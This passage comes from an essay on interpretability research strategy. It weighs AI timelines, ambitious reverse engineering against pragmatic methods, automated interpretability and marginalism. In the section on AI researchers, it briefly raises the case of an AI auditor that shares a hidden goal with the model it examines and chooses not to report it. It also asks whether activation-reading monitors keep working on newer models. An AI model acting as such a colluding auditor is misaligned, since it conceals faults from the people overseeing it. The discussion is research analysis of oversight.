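Research groups set different goals partly because they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. In the spring of 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to need another five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence, and wanted to gain time for interpretability. He hoped export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready.

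Amodei thinks every advance improves the odds somewhat, even if these dates leave too little time for full understanding. The same reasoning supports partial methods. DeepMind's team cites the possibility of fairly early AGI as one reason to work on problems within reach today, and Anthropic's range of 6 to 18 months runs only to the middle of 2028.

Gao describes the programme as a big bet with a big payoff, says it might not even be possible, and gives no forecast in the post. A commenter who supports the programme thinks there are plausibly more than a few years left, and says research should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

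Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the ambitious programme has a 20% chance of succeeding if it gets ten years, and a 25% chance of getting them. Its chance of succeeding in time is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. If AI researchers could do the same work in three years, and the chance of having three years is 60%, the chance of success rises to 12%. Someone who accepts the second estimate has a much better reason to work on reverse engineering now, even if human researchers alone would be far too slow.

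### Understanding held by AI researchers

Using AI to do interpretability research changes what the research would achieve. Olah compared this to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check far more cases than a person could by hand. Many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying because nobody could understand all of it. Olah admitted to a similar reaction to interpretability done by AI.

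His more serious objection was that if one AI system certifies that another is safe, people still have to know whether to trust the first. There may be ways to deal with this, but Olah thought many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. For example, an auditor that had been through the same training as the model it was examining might have the same hidden goal and a reason not to report it. Olah preferred to have AI speed up the research and people verify the important parts. He also said that Anthropic would gladly accept full automation if that proved to be the best approach.

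Automation has since become normal. AI agents ran the experiments behind many of the neuron descriptions for Qwen3.6, and Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on networks at a scale people could not manage. In November 2026 the blogger tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. Using weaker models would help with trust, because people have more reason to rely on a weak model they have studied for years than on a new one. But an auditor may be looking for exactly the ways in which a stronger model differs from weaker ones.

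Whether interpretability research done by AI systems would count as understanding depends on what understanding means. If the systems can predict what a model will do, or find the change that corrects a fault, people can check their results without following the reasoning. For assurances about untried inputs, a computer-checked proof would be enough, like the one mathematicians eventually obtained for the four-colour theorem. An explanation in ordinary language has no such check, and an AI system that wrote millions of them could be wrong in ways that nobody noticed.

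Delegating the understanding to a computer can't satisfy someone who wants people to be able to state the model's algorithm. It removes much of the objection about unmanageable detail, since a computer can hold far more detail than a person, but it also gives up part of what attracted Olah to the goal.

### Facts and purposes

Many of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers will learn more about whether a large model can score above zero on a stricter measure, whether a monitor that reads activations still works on next year's models, and how much of the work AI can take over. DeepMind's team has said it would be glad to see reverse engineering succeed, and Gao has said it may be impossible, so neither has ruled out changing goals.

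Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Olah wanted to be able to say that a model will never lie, while Lindsey wants to find out why a model did something harmful. A method can be excellent for one of these purposes and useless for the other. Olah also thought neural networks would be worth studying for their beauty even if there were no urgent safety problems. DeepMind's team sympathises with that feeling but does not set its priorities by it, and doesn't much care whether its work is still called mechanistic interpretability.

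The argument over what Ngo calls marginalism is partly about whether incremental work can substantially reduce the risk from AI, which is a question of fact, and partly about how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is a value judgment. Ngo complains that large parts of AI safety no longer even aim to solve the problem of making AI share human goals, and only try to reduce the risk somewhat, though he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of this work. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that some people simply believe such work can reduce the risk substantially.

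The sides have similar views on what the field as a whole should do. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want some researchers to continue undirected basic science, though they disagree among themselves about how many. Gao's sharpest critic wants the field to include most of the ambitious projects, because they are especially likely to provide new kinds of tools and to work on very different AI systems. The commenter who expects ambitious methods to be able to achieve more eventually also thinks pragmatic interpretability is great. Another commenter was pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

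The advice in DeepMind's announcement was only about how the field should shift from its mix of work in December 2025. Nanda and his co-authors thought that more of the researchers who shared their goals should become pragmatic. Suppose somebody wants a fifth of interpretability researchers to work on full reverse engineering. If half already do, the next person to join should do something else, but if only a tenth do, that person should take up reverse engineering. Anthropic's team has since moved in the pragmatic direction too, so the same opinion about the right mix could now lead to the opposite advice.
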